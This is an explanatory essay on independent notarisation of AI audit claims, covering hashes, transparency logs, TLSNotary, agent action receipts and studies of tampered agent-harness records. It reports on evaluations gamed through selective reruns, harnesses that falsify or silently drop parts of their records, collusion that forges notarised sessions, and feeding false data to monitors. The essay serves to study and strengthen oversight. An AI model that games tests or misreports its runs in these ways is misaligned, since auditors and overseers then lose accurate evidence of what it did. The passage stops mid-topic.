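# One Notary or Several: What Independent Attestation of AI Audit Claims Protects Against and What It Leaves Exposed

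## What a notary does when it signs an audit claim

In independent attestation, an outside party signs a record of something that a company or computer system did, so that others can rely on the record without depending on the company alone. In AI auditing, the record may concern a safety test, a training run, or an action by an AI agent, such as a payment. The audited party is the company, operator or agent whose conduct the record describes. A notary is an outside party that signs a statement, called an attestation, about something it observed or checked. The relying party is anyone who uses the attestation to make a decision, such as a regulator, a customer or a court.

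Suppose a developer makes the following claim about a new model M, which we will call the release-test claim: "before release, model M was run on all 400 tasks of test T, and file R holds every result". The developer ran the test on its own computers, and its own staff wrote R. A regulator who opens R is therefore reading the developer's account of its own conduct, which bringing in a notary is meant to change.

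### From three files to one signed statement

The developer starts by hashing three files: the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), the test set T and the results file R. A hash function is a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string, which is 256 bits long for the common function SHA-256. Anyone who runs it on the same file gets the same string. Changing one character of the file gives a different string, and nobody knows a practical way to build two files with the same hash. The three hashes identify the exact files without disclosing them, which helps when the weights are a trade secret and the test questions must stay out of the next model's training data. But a hash doesn't hide content that can be guessed. If R held only the headline score, a whole number from 0 to 400, anyone could hash all 401 candidates and see which one matched.

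The developer writes the claim and the three hashes into a short statement and sends it to the notary. How much the notary can check depends on what else it receives. With only the hashes, it can check little beyond whether they have the right length. If it also has T and R, it can recompute two of the hashes, count 400 tasks in T and match each task to a line in R. If it has its own access to the machines, it can watch the run. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Data Validation and Certification Server Protocols* (Adams, Sylvester and colleagues, 2001) makes part of this distinction in an experimental design for a notary-like server. One of the server's services certifies that the requester presented the actual data. Another certifies only that the requester claimed to possess the data, because the requester sent a hash instead. The paper notes that this weaker service is also called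 time stamping.

The notary then adds the time from its own clock and signs the statement with a private key, which it keeps secret. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. According to *Digital Signatures*, a page by the US standards agency NIST, a successful check gives assurance that the claimed signatory signed the information and that nobody has modified it since. A recipient such as the regulator can also use the signature as evidence to show a third party who signed, according to NIST's *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)*, so the notary cannot easily disown its attestation later.

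Finally, the regulator recomputes the hashes of the files it holds, compares them with those in the attestation, and checks the signature with the notary's public key. It has to get that key from a source the developer does not control. If the developer holds the notary's private key, or can pass off its own key as the notary's, the signature is no better evidence than the developer's own claim.

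### Where the attestation goes

Left with the developer, an attestation may never reach anyone. The developer or the notary can instead enter it in a transparency log, a public append-only list whose cryptographic structure exposes later changes. The main working example comes from the web, where logs record the certificates that let a browser recognise a site. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, set out the mechanism. The log operator hashes every entry, hashes those hashes in pairs, and keeps pairing until one hash remains, the root. This structure is a Merkle tree. The operator signs the root, and that one signature covers every entry beneath it. With seven entries the tree looks like this, each letter standing for a hash:

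```
                    root
                 /        \
              k              l
            /   \          /   \
          g       h       i     j
         / \     / \     / \    |
        a   b   c   d   e   f   |
entry   1   2   3   4   5   6   7
```

Suppose the release-test attestation is entry 4. To confirm that the log contains it, a regulator asks for an inclusion proof, which in this tree is the three hashes c, g and l. The regulator hashes its own copy of the attestation to get d, then c with d to get h, g with h to get k, and k with l to get the root. *CBOR Object Signing and Encryption (COSE) Receipts* (Steele, Birkholz and colleagues, 2026), a standard for packaging such proofs, has the verifier recompute the root this way and then check the operator's signature over it. The proof stays short as the log grows, needing only about twenty hashes for a million entries.

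A consistency proof shows that nobody has rewritten a log's earlier entries as the log has grown. After the operator added entry 4, the log's root was k. A regulator who kept k can ask for a consistency proof when the log has seven entries. Here the proof is the single hash l. Hashing k with l gives the current root only if the first four entries are still in place, unaltered and in the same order.

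Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a log lets interested people notice a bad entry but does not prevent one. They note that an operator can return a signed timestamp for an entry and never add it, which the submitter learns only by asking for an inclusion proof later. An operator can also show different people two different trees, each of which passes every check on its own. Laurie and colleagues therefore conclude that users must treat each log as a trusted third party unless another mechanism lets them compare views. One such mechanism is witnesses, parties that cosign a log's state after checking that it extends the earlier one.

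### Four readings of the same signature

A regulator might take a valid attestation of the release-test claim to mean that R existed at the stated time, that the notary saw the run that produced R, that R's contents are true, or that R is complete. These are separate propositions, and the requirements for establishing them differ greatly.

A notary can attest that a file existed at a given time with very little work. *Internet X.509 Public Key Infrastructure Time-Stamp Protocol (TSP)* (Adams, Cain and colleagues, 2001) specifies a service in which an authority receives a hash, attaches a time from a trustworthy source and signs. The authority must not examine the hash beyond checking its length. The hash is a few dozen bytes whether the file is a one-page table or the full weights of a large model. A stamp dated before release is useful because it rules out the possibility that somebody wrote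 R afterwards. But the file may be much older than its stamp, so a results file left over from last year's model can get a stamp this morning. A developer could also have ten different results files stamped before release and publish the one it liked best, with a genuine stamp.

A notary that attests to having seen R produced makes a stronger claim, and it needs a channel to the event itself. TLSNotary, a software project for proving what a website sent to a user, provides one such channel. In an ordinary encrypted web session the user and the server share the same secret key, so the user can fabricate a transcript that looks authentic. TLSNotary's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the notary joins the session through a cryptographic protocol that splits the key, so the user can no longer forge the server's messages alone. The notary sees the time, the length of the messages, the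 number of round trips and the type of encryption, but not the content. The protocol requires the user to upload far more data than is being notarised. For an upgrade planned for 2025, the project expected an upload of about 39 megabytes to notarise a 100-kilobyte reply. A relying party who took no part in the session still has to trust that the user has not influenced or compromised the notary.

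Like the user who holds the whole key, a developer that tests M on its own machines can write any R it wants. A notary that signs R afterward has seen only a file. To witness the test, the notary has to take part in the run.

Observing data does not establish that they are true either. TLSNotary can establish that a given server sent certain data, but not that the data are correct. The same limit applies to *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust* (SCITT), the standard for logging signed statements about software that the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published in June 2026. Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, in *An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, compare registration in such a log to notarisation, but state that registering a statement proves only who produced it, and that the producer may have made a false statement by accident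 or on purpose. A notary could partly check the release-test claim by regrading M's saved answers itself, which would catch a grading script that marks wrong answers as correct but not answers that came from a different model.

To check completeness, the notary can confirm that R covers "all 400 tasks" by looking for a line in R for each task listed in T. But it cannot tell from R whether the file includes "every result". Suppose M solves any given task on half of its attempts. One honest run gives about 200 passes. If the developer runs each task three times and keeps a pass whenever one turns up, the expected share of passes is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%, and R shows about 350. Each of the 400 lines is a real output of M on the right task, the hashes match, the time is correct, and the signature verifies. A notary that watched only the runs the developer invited it to watch will have seen nothing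 wrong, and the 800 omitted attempts leave no trace in R.

A log does not fix this. Some log structures can prove that a particular record is absent from the log, but the missing record may still describe something that happened. Birkholz and colleagues acknowledge that a party can refuse to register its statements, or submit some and hold back others. They advise relying parties not to accept a statement that lacks a receipt from a log they trust. This gives a developer a reason to register statements it wants accepted, but no reason to register its discarded runs. Evidence of coverage, meaning that the records include every event the claim is about, has to come from somewhere other than the records.

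### What a receipt for an AI agent leaves unclaimed

The same limits appear, item by item, in *A SCITT Profile for AI-Agent Action Receipts* (Toraman, 2026), which defines a small signed record for each action that an AI agent takes through a "governed boundary", a controlled gateway where software admits, refuses or dispatches the action. The proposal is an individual draft submitted to the IETF in August 2026. It expires in February 2027, no working group has adopted it, and Toraman reports no published demonstration of registering these receipts with an external log. It is therefore weak evidence of practice, but the limits it sets out follow from what signatures are and hold whether or not the draft is adopted.

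A receipt attests that the record is tamper-evident under the issuer's key and that the signature covers the recorded fields. Toraman then lists what it does not attest, and forbids anyone conforming to the draft from implying otherwise:

- that the recorded inputs were true, complete or timely
- that the policy governing the agent was adequate
- that no action took place outside the instrumented boundary
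- that the agent was correct, safe or wise
- that a named person approved this exact action before it ran
- that the downstream system carried the action out successfully
- that any physical effect followed

Even the status "EXECUTED" means only that the gateway dispatched or attempted the action. The signer chooses the time written on a receipt, and a series of receipts whose times run backwards can still conform. Each receipt contains the hash of the one before it, so deleting a receipt from the middle of a series leaves a broken link. To detect a deletion from the end, the verifier needs an authenticated record of how far the series had reached. If the operator withholds both the last receipts and that record, the remaining series shows no defect.

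The operator, who is the party being audited, signs these receipts with its own system, so a notary's signature would resolve some items on the list. An outside clock would replace a time chosen by the signer. A notary that checked the approval before the agent acted could also attest to that approval. But a notary at one gateway has no record of actions that take another route, so the item about actions outside the boundary would remain. In the release test, for example, the developer might have run T on a second computing cluster a week earlier and gotten worse results.

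Toraman also says that a verifier must not report that no evidence exists just because it has received no acceptable evidence. For example, a regulator with no record of a failed run can conclude only that nobody supplied one.

### Forgery, backdating, equivocation and suppression

Attestations can fail their relying parties in four ways, two of which are forgery and backdating. Forgery is a valid attestation of something that did not happen. For example, the regulator holds a properly signed statement that M ran on all 400 tasks, but the developer ran only 250 and invented the other results. Backdating gives an attestation a time earlier than the real one. For example, the developer releases M on Monday and runs the test on Thursday, but the signed statement is dated the previous Friday.

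Equivocation, or a split view, is signing conflicting statements and showing different ones to different relying parties. For example, the regulator might receive an attestation of a results file with 200 passes while customers receive one with 350, each validly signed and presented as R. Either a notary or a log operator can equivocate. Suppression is keeping a true record from being made, signed, published or returned to someone who asks for it. For example, the notary might attest to a run in which M did badly, but the regulator might request all records of M and not receive that one. Forgery, backdating and equivocation leave a signed falsehood or contradiction that somebody may later expose, whereas suppression can leave nothing to examine.

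Collusion, secret cooperation between the notary and the audited party or among notaries, is only one way any of these four failures can happen. A thief with the notary's private key can forge and backdate without the notary knowing, and a deceived notary can sign an invented R in good faith. A wrongly set clock produces a false date by accident. A server outage or a court order can suppress a record even if the notary's staff are honest. A relying party can require t-of-n agreement, under which a statement counts only if at least t of n named notaries sign it. This changes how many of them must collude, err or go silent before a failure affects that party.

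## What one independent notary protects against

A notary's signature adds something to the audited party's signature only if the notary is structurally independent, meaning that the audited party does not control the notary, its signing key or its view of the event. In the release test, the developer's internal audit team fails the first condition because the developer can order the team to sign. An outside firm that keeps its key on the developer's servers fails the second because any administrator of those servers can sign in the firm's name. An outside firm that guards its key well still fails the third if it sees only the files the developer chooses to send.

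Whether a notary meets the third condition depends on the claim. A timestamping service that receives only a hash can observe that the hash existed on Friday, but it can't observe M answering 400 tasks. It is therefore independent for a statement about the hash but not for one about the run. Payment doesn't by itself violate the definition, because hiring a notary doesn't give the developer control over it, though the fee may give the notary a motive to collude.

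Several existing products move the signature away from the AI agent but leave it under the control of the company that runs the agent. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) surveys them before proposing a different design. In Agent Receipts, an open specification, the agent's own platform signs. Pipelock, a security gateway, signs in a separate process beside the agent, but the operator runs that process too, and a third-party signer is only on the product's roadmap. AgentROA, a proposed internet standard, sends receipts to a public log, but the operator controls the gateway that signs them. The separate signers in Pipelock and AgentROA can stop a hacked agent from rewriting its own history, but they can't stop the operator from doing so. Figuera is promoting a rival protocol, and the survey is inconsistent about one competitor, Signet, which it describes as letting the called server sign with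 its own key and then marks as lacking that feature.

### What a self-signed record leaves open

Suppose an operator keeps a 30-entry log as a hash chain, where each entry's hash covers that entry and the previous hash. If somebody changes only entry 12, its stored hash no longer matches. But the operator can change entry 12, recompute hashes 12 to 30 and sign the new final hash in well under a second, and the result passes every check. Once a notary has signed the original final hash, which it can do without reading any entries, anyone who compares that hash with the rewritten chain's final hash can detect the change.

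That protection starts when the notary signs, so it does not cover entries that were false when the operator wrote them. An AI agent's harness, the code that passes messages between a language model and its tools and runs the tools, also writes the record of the run. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the framework. Three kept an append-only log that the framework itself wrote, and the other thirteen kept nothing of the kind.

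A language model made these judgements, quoting a file and line for each one. A model from a second company repeated the work, also found no checkable record, and agreed on fifteen of the sixteen verdicts. The human annotators who rechecked other parts of the audit did not check this one, and the audit left out products without public source code, such as Claude Code. Still, two models searched the same code and neither found the feature, which is decent evidence, and anyone can repeat the search.

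The researchers then gave one harness, aider, a hash chain over its own record and made it falsify that record during the run. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in 14 others it added a sentence the model had never produced. The hash chain verified in all 28 runs. This follows from how a hash chain works, so more runs would have given the same result.

The more surprising finding was that records can be incomplete without sabotage. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, sometimes rejects a model's reply, for example when the model requests three tool calls at once and the harness accepts only one. It then asks the model to try again, without saving the rejected reply or the rejection. This happened in 19 of 28 runs with one model. Everything in the records of those runs was true, and they appeared complete.

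### Comparing the record with an outside ledger

Dai and colleagues tested whether a careful reader would notice a false record. They ran five harnesses on fourteen software tasks and made one change to each of 115 records, either removing a message, altering one, or adding one that never happened. They kept fixing their method until a strong model that saw the original and the altered copy side by side could not pick out the altered one more often than chance. The results therefore concern careful alterations rather than clumsy ones.

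Three AI models and a panel of people then read the records one at a time. Claude Sonnet 5 had the best balance, flagging 49% of the altered records and 5% of the clean ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered records, but also 42% of the clean ones. The people, with each verdict decided by a majority of three readers, flagged 37% of the altered records and 10% of the clean ones. The three models correctly named what had gone wrong in a run in 74% to 91% of cases. So a reader can reach a correct conclusion from a record without being able to tell reliably whether anyone has tampered with it.

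The researchers' alternative was a second record, which they call a ledger, written by a separate process that the harness could not alter. The process monitors two points that no harness can avoid. At one, it logs every request to the model and every reply, and at the other, it logs every program the harness starts and every file that changes. A script then compares the ledger with the harness's record in both directions. A message found only in the ledger was omitted from the record, and one found only in the record was invented or rewritten.

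For the cleanest test, the researchers fixed the comparison rules before collecting 84 new runs driven by GPT-5.5. The comparison detected 64 of 66 alterations and falsely flagged none of the 84 clean records. It also reported missing messages in 15 of the clean records, correctly, because SWE-agent had dropped those calls. The rules were strict enough to catch mismatches. When the researchers compared clean records from this test and an earlier one with the ledger of the wrong run, the script flagged all 199.

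False alarms were more common in the earlier test, which used five record formats. The script flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exceptions that the researchers had named in advance. The number fell to 1 only after they added exceptions for text that a harness legitimately writes itself. An auditor meeting an unfamiliar format should therefore expect some false alarms at first. The comparison was better at catching alterations, reporting 109 of 115.

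A harness can also give the model false data, which then enters the ledger. The researchers created this case by changing a failed test result to a pass before it reached either the model or the record. The log of model traffic therefore contained the false result, but the log of programs contained the test's exit code, the number a program returns to signal success or failure. The exit code revealed the change in all 11 runs where there was a failure to hide. A notary that observes only one channel can be fed false data through that channel, so the third condition of structural independence concerns what the notary can observe and not only its key.

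Dai and colleagues assume that the operator, the party running the setup, is honest. Their ledger is independent of the harness, but a company running both could rewrite both. To address this, they retrieved the model provider's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the GPT-5.5 runs. Every copy matched the ledger byte for byte, and comparing the records with the provider's copies gave the same findings. Here, only the provider's copies are structurally independent of the operator. Where no such copies exist, the researchers describe the ledger as only a consistency check under the operator's control.

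For the release-test claim, the equivalent would be a notary that logs every task entering the machine that runs M and every answer leaving it. If the developer ran each task three times on that machine and kept the best attempt, the log would hold 1,200 answers and R would hold 400. The log and R have to be compared mechanically, though. When Dai and colleagues simply gave their AI readers the ledger along with the record, the readers got no better at identifying what had gone wrong.

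### Receipts signed by the service that gets the call

One way to put the signer outside is to use the services that an agent already calls, such as a bank's payment system or a booking site. They see the agent's request arrive, and the agent's operator does not run them. Figuera built a protocol called Sello on this idea. It distinguishes the agent's operator, who runs the software, from its owner, the person or company on whose behalf it acts. A call goes as follows:

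1. The agent calls a service and presents an authorisation token, a signed credential that contains the owner's public encryption key.
2. The service checks the signature on the token. An agent that had swapped in a different encryption key would have broken that signature.
3. The service carries out the request or refuses it. It then writes a receipt with the type of action, the result, the time, and the hashes of the input and output.
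4. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, and signs the encrypted receipt with the service's own private key.
5. The service submits the receipt to a public transparency log, which returns an inclusion proof.

Later the owner computes the hash of the token and asks the log for every receipt containing that hash. The owner checks each inclusion proof, looks up the service's public key in a registry, verifies the signature, and decrypts the receipt. The agent and its operator never hold a signing key, so they cannot forge a receipt from an honest service or alter one without invalidating its signature. These checks do not rule out suppression, in which the log omits receipts or the agent never calls a service at all.

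Sello also protects against a thief who steals a service's key and signs receipts with false dates. Suppose someone steals the key on 1 March and the service revokes it on 10 March. On 12 March the thief signs a receipt dated 20 February. The owner's software ignores that date and checks when the log accepted the receipt, which was after the revocation, so it rejects the receipt. A forged receipt that entered the log on 5 March would still pass. If the log is honest, forged receipts pass only if they entered it during the nine days between the theft and the revocation.

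The cryptography takes little computing time or storage. Figuera measured a receipt at 467 bytes, which took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds to create and 0.28 milliseconds to verify. If an outside service graded M's 400 answers one at a time and issued a receipt for each, the receipts would occupy about 187 kilobytes and take less than a fifth of a second of computing time to create. These figures come from a laptop with a simulated log, and Figuera did not measure how long it takes to submit a receipt to a real log. A service could submit receipts in the background after it has answered the agent.

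The protocol's weak point is adoption, which Figuera puts at zero in 2026. Services have no reason to issue receipts unless a law, a payment system or their customers require them. The design also suits some audits poorly. If the operator also runs the service, as with a company's internal database, the service's signature is the operator's own. And when the audited party owns the agent, as an AI developer usually would, only that party can read the receipts. Figuera suggests also encrypting them for a regulator, but has not built this.

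### Splitting the keys of a web session

TLSNotary gets an outside signature without the service's cooperation. It does this by splitting the session key, as described earlier, so the user can't fabricate the server's replies alone.

In an ordinary session, the user's computer (the client) picks a secret number c and the server picks a secret number s. Each sends the other its number multiplied by G, a fixed public point on an elliptic curve. Computing cG from c is easy, but nobody knows a practical way to recover c from cG. The client computes c(sG) and the server computes s(cG), which are the same point, and both sides derive the session's keys from it.

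Kalka and Kirejczyk (2024), in *A Comprehensive Review of TLSNotary Protocol*, set out how the notary joins this exchange. The notary picks its own secret number n and sends nG to the client. The client adds this to its own cG and sends the sum to the server, which treats it as an ordinary public value and multiplies it by s. Meanwhile the client computes c(sG) and the notary computes n(sG). Added together, the two pieces give the server's result:

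c(sG) + n(sG) = (c + n)sG = s(cG + nG)

The session's secret is one coordinate of that point. The client and the notary combine their pieces using multi-party computation, a set of techniques for calculating a joint result while keeping each side's input private, and each ends up with a share of the secret. If they added their pieces in the open, each would learn the whole secret.

For the rest of the session, the client and the notary must cooperate to encrypt each request, check the code that authenticates each reply, and decrypt the reply. Only the client sees the text. Neither can invent a reply from the server on its own, because producing a valid authentication code requires both shares. The notary reveals its share only after the connection to the server has closed. It then signs commitments to the data, which fix the content without disclosing it, and the client can later show selected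 parts to others. The method currently works with version 1.2 of TLS, the web's encryption protocol, but not with the newer 1.3.

A notarised session authenticates what the server sent, so the server has to belong to someone other than the audited party. Suppose an outside testing company graded M and posted a score of 212 out of 400 on the company's website. A notarised session can prove to a regulator that the website displayed that score. But if the developer runs M on its own server and notarises a session with that server, the attestation shows only that the developer's machine sent certain answers to the developer.

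### When the relying party can be the verifier

A regulator could hold the other part of the key itself instead of relying on a notary. This is called direct verification. The regulator would then know that it had not helped the developer fabricate the session, and would not need to trust any outside witness. According to TLSNotary's *Zero-knowledge ≠ trustless*, this works only if the party that needs convincing is online during the session and nobody else needs convincing. The regulator still depends on the website to display true information and on the web's certificate system to identify the site.

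In most audits, at least one of these conditions fails. A court may want to know in two years what the website displayed, and a thousand customers can't all join the same session. Nobody can add a witness afterwards, because by then the client could have fabricated everything. The alternative is delegated verification, in which a notary takes part on behalf of the others and signs an attestation that anyone can check later. The regulator's direct check would not help the court much, because the court can't rule out that the regulator and the developer invented the session together. To the court, the regulator is another notary. Kalka and Kirejczyk write that a relying party that accepts a notary's attestation "must absolutely trust the Notary".

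Direct verification is also slow, because the client and the verifier exchange so much data. TLSNotary's *Introducing Proxy Mode* (2026) describes a faster option, in which the verifier relays encrypted messages between the client and the server and keeps a copy it can't read. After the session, the client proves that the messages belong to a genuine session with that server. It does this with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing the data behind it.

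TLSNotary's *Proxy mode benchmarks* (2026) reports that a 1-kilobyte request with a 2-kilobyte reply took 14.5 seconds with split keys and 1.6 seconds with the faster option over a simulated cable connection. Over fibre, the times were 3.6 and 1.0 seconds. The faster option assumes that no attacker controls the route between the verifier and the website, since such an attacker could redirect the connection to a fake server. It also lets the verifier learn which website the client is using, and the website may block a connection that comes from a data centre. TLSNotary's developers recommend split keys when the client may be dishonest and the stakes are high, which describes most audits. For a test with a few outside sessions, an extra thirteen seconds per session over cable hardly matters.

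### Notarised model calls in VET

*VET Your Agent* (Grigor, Birnbach and colleagues, 2025) applies these notarised sessions to AI agents. VET stands for Verifiable Execution Traces. Many agents are small programs that run on a server the operator controls, send prompts to a model at a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and act on the replies. The paper treats the operator as the attacker, who can swap in a cheaper model, edit a reply, or write one and present it as the agent's decision.

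Each agent in VET has an identity document that lists the model it uses, the web address it calls, hashes of the procedures that build its prompts and read the model's replies, and the notary's public key. The hash of the whole document is the agent's identity, so changing the model produces a different agent. To check a decision, a relying party first verifies the notary's signature on the session with the model provider. It then confirms that the prompt and the reply fit the procedures in the document, and finally that the decision matches the reply.

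The researchers measured how much this slows an agent down, using 500-byte messages and 1-kilobyte replies. Each multiple in the table is the measured time divided by the time for a direct call.

| Model | Direct call | First notarised message | 32nd notarised message |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.18 s | 3.30 s (1.5×) | 7.30 s (3.4×) |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.80 s | 2.46 s (1.4×) | 6.61 s (3.7×) |
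| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.59 s | 5.34 s (1.2×) | 8.86 s (1.9×) |
| Ministral 3B | 0.75 s | 1.33 s (1.8×) | 5.94 s (7.9×) |
| Ministral 8B | 0.90 s | 1.59 s (1.8×) | 6.03 s (6.7×) |

Grigor and colleagues summarise the overhead as typically below three times a direct call. That is fair for a first message, but by the 32nd message four of the five models were above it. The added time at that point is similar for every model, between 4.3 and 5.2 seconds, so the relative slowdown is largest for the fastest models. The added time grows because each request to the model contains the entire conversation so far, and the notary's work increases with the amount of text. Their notary could carry at most 64 kilobytes each way per session, or very roughly 16,000 tokens of English, which a long-running agent would soon exceed. The researchers suggest summarising older parts of the conversation to shorten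 the text.

They also compared this with a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of a processor that can attest to the software running inside it. Passing the traffic through such hardware added only about 1% to 20% overhead. But the hardware handles the unencrypted prompts and passwords, and the relying party has to trust its manufacturer. According to TLSNotary's *Where does your trust live?* (2026), the payments protocol Peer accepted this trade-off and cut its checks from about thirty seconds to under one second. TLSNotary's developers admit they are not neutral about that choice.

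Grigor and colleagues built VeriTrade, a trading agent that uses both methods. Market prices are public, so it fetches them through the trusted hardware, and it notarises its calls to Claude Haiku 4.5, which makes the trading decisions. A notarised decision took 5.8 seconds on average, against 4.2 seconds with the hardware, a difference that is unimportant for an agent that trades periodically. But the combined proof is only as strong as its weakest part. Someone who broke into the hardware could feed the agent false prices and get a validly notarised decision based on them.

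VET assumes that the model provider is honest, so it suits a company that builds an agent on somebody else's model. It would not help a regulator that doubts a developer's tests of its own model. It also assumes that the notary follows the protocol and keeps its key safe.

### What one honest notary stops

A single honest, structurally independent notary prevents three kinds of deception by the audited party and needs a different amount of access for each.

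- Later edits need the least access. Once the notary has signed the hash of R, the developer can't change 200 passes to 350 without producing a file that no longer matches. The notary may have seen nothing but the hash.
- Inventing an event is harder to stop, because the notary needs its own view of the event. It could log M's answers as they leave the machine, or hold a share of the keys to the session with an outside testing company. A notary that sees only the finished file would have put a valid timestamp on all 28 of aider's false records.
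- Backdating requires only that the date come from the notary's clock or from a log. A developer that runs the test on Thursday can't get an attestation dated the previous Friday. It can still present a genuine old attestation as if it were new, and Grigor and colleagues acknowledge that VET doesn't prevent this, so the relying party has to check that the date and the model's hash are the ones it asked about.

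## How a single notary can certify something false

These protections all depend on the notary signing only what it saw. Suppose the developer in the release test has no control over the notary, its key or its view of the run, and that M passed 200 of the 400 tasks. The regulator can still receive a valid attestation of a file showing 350 passes. The notary may have agreed to lie, lost control of its key, given way to pressure, or signed false data in good faith. The signature verifies in every case, so the regulator can't tell from the attestation whether any of this happened.

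### A notary that works with the client

A notary that only timestamps files can easily collude with a developer by signing whatever hash and date the developer asks for. In TLSNotary, neither the client nor the notary can forge the server's replies alone, but they can do it together by combining their shares of the session keys.

The client and the notary each contribute a secret number to the session, c and n respectively. If they tell each other these numbers, either can compute the session's secret, (c + n)sG, and derive every key from it. They can then write a page that reads "350 out of 400", encrypt it, and attach a correct authentication code, as if the outside testing company's website had sent it.

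The colluders still need the real server's temporary public key. According to TLSNotary, the proof contains this key and the website's domain name, and a relying party can check the key against the site's certificate. They can get the key by opening a genuine connection to the testing company's website and closing it before requesting a page. They then invent the page and the notary signs it. When the regulator checks the result, the signature is the notary's, the server key belongs to the testing company, and the text matches what the notary signed.

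According to TLSNotary, cryptographers call this a designated-verifier proof because it convinces only the party that took part in the session. The zero-knowledge proofs that let a client reveal part of a page don't help against this collusion, because they show that the revealed part matches the session the notary signed for, and the colluders made that session up. According to TLSNotary's *Proxy Mode*, the faster relay option is open to the same collusion. The design by Grigor and colleagues for AI agents' calls to a model hides the prompts from the notary but doesn't protect the relying party if the notary lies.

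The regulator's best chance of catching the fraud is to ask the testing company what it posted or, if the page is public, to load it directly. But people mostly need notarised sessions for pages that the relying party can't load, such as those behind a login.

Receipts signed by the service that an AI agent calls have a similar weakness. Suppose a grading company scores M's answers and uses Figuera's protocol, Sello, to issue a receipt for each one. The developer sends 250 answers and pays the company to sign 400 receipts. The 150 extra receipts are validly signed and appear in the public log, and Figuera concedes that the owner can't detect this fraud from a single receipt.

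Figuera suggests comparing services as a defence. An agent that really books a flight might call both an airline and a payment company, so a payment receipt without an airline receipt looks suspicious. Figuera presents this as an extra precaution without a guarantee, and Sello assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is honest. The comparison doesn't help in the release test if the grading company is the only service involved. If M also ran on an outside cloud provider that issued its own receipts, the regulator could compare the 250 model calls with the 400 grades.

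A dishonest service can also report a real event twice. After a real $500 payment, it can encrypt the same details again and sign a second receipt. The owner's software treats two receipts as one event if they match in service, token, action, hashes, and time to the nearest second. But the service writes the time on the receipt, so it can date the copy ten minutes later, and the software will count a second payment.

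### A key in the wrong hands

An intruder can issue false attestations in a notary's name without the notary's cooperation. The best-documented case involves web certificates, the signed statements that tell a browser which public key belongs to which website. Here the authority that issues the certificate is the notary, and the browser is the relying party. In 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate authority, and issued certificates in its name. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012), written for the security firm Fox-IT, reconstructs the breach.

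The intruder got into DigiNotar's outer web servers on 17 June 2011, reached the servers that issued certificates on 1 July, and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar detected the breach on 19 July and revoked the false certificates it knew about, and by the end of the month it believed it had contained the intrusion. But it had missed at least one, for google.com. That certificate became public on 28 August, after an attacker had used it for weeks to pose as Google.

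The investigators identified 531 false certificates and warned that the list was incomplete. They counted 298,140 internet addresses that the attack had reached, 95% of them in Iran. They called this a very rough measure of the number of people affected, since several people can share an address and some older browsers don't show up in the data. They could make the count only because many browsers check with the issuing authority whether a certificate is still valid, and DigiNotar's server had logged those requests.

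DigiNotar kept its keys in a hardware security module, a separate device that holds keys and signs on request, and staff activated each key with a smartcard. The intruder could use a key without copying it by controlling a server that could send requests to the device while the key was active. According to the logs, some servers signed routine lists automatically, which means that staff had left keys active. Even if a notary truthfully says that its key has never left its hardware, a stranger may have used the key.

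The cleanup was harder because DigiNotar kept the logs of the certificates it issued on the same servers that issued them. The intruder controlled all eight servers, and Hoogstraaten and colleagues found that someone had tampered with the logs, so the absence of a suspicious entry couldn't rule out a false certificate. The software may also have been able to produce a false certificate with the same serial number and dates as a genuine one. Nobody could separate the genuine certificates from the false ones, so browsers had to stop accepting all of them, including those of honest customers. According to *Operation Black Tulip*, from the EU cybersecurity agency ENISA, the attack bankrupted DigiNotar, which hadn't immediately reported it to customers or the government.

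Suppose a notary has signed sixty release tests for various developers and discovers that an intruder has been able to use its key for three weeks. If the notary's only record of what it signed is on servers the intruder controlled, a regulator has little choice but to discard all sixty. The regulator could still accept entries that an outside transparency log recorded before the break-in, which is why Sello relies on the log's clock rather than the signer's.

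A competitor of the developer could also steal the key and use it to sign a file in which M fails 390 tasks. With TLSNotary, anyone who holds the notary's signing key can act as both the notary and the client, and so has both shares of the session key from the start.

### A notary under pressure

A notary can also sign because someone forces it to. A government might order it to certify a test that never took place, or a developer that supplies most of its income might threaten to leave. A notary can meet the definition of structural independence for years and still give in to this kind of pressure once.

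The designs described so far don't address this. Figuera assumes an attacker who can control the agent, its operator's machines and the network between them, but can't obtain the services' keys. That doesn't cover a coerced service, which still has its key and uses it as instructed. TLSNotary comes closest, since it requires the relying party to trust that the client hasn't influenced the notary, but no step in the protocol checks this.

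Whoever runs a notary's operations can decide what it signs, and DigiNotar gives some idea of how quickly an outsider can take over that role. On 3 September 2011, four days after the company called in Fox-IT, it had an operational director acting on behalf of the Dutch state. The state stepped in to limit the damage, with the agreement of DigiNotar's board, and there is no suggestion that it ordered a false certificate.

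A notary whose signing key is stolen may learn of a false attestation from the newspapers. If the notary is coerced, its staff know when they sign, so one of them could refuse, resign or tell the regulator, unless they are also ordered not to talk. Dividing the signing key among several employees makes pressure on any one of them less effective, but it helps little if the pressure falls on their employer, which can instruct them all.

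### An honest notary and false data

A notary can certify something false without doing anything wrong. A website can serve false data in a genuine session, which IPTF, a group in the Ethereum blockchain project, lists as a risk for notarised sessions. In the release test, the developer might load a stronger model in place of M onto the machine that the notary is watching. The notary would then accurately log 350 correct answers from the wrong model.

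In that example the developer controls what the notary sees, so the notary fails the third condition of structural independence. An outsider can also deceive a notary that meets the condition, as happened on 18 April 2026 to a verifier working for KelpDAO, a cryptocurrency project.

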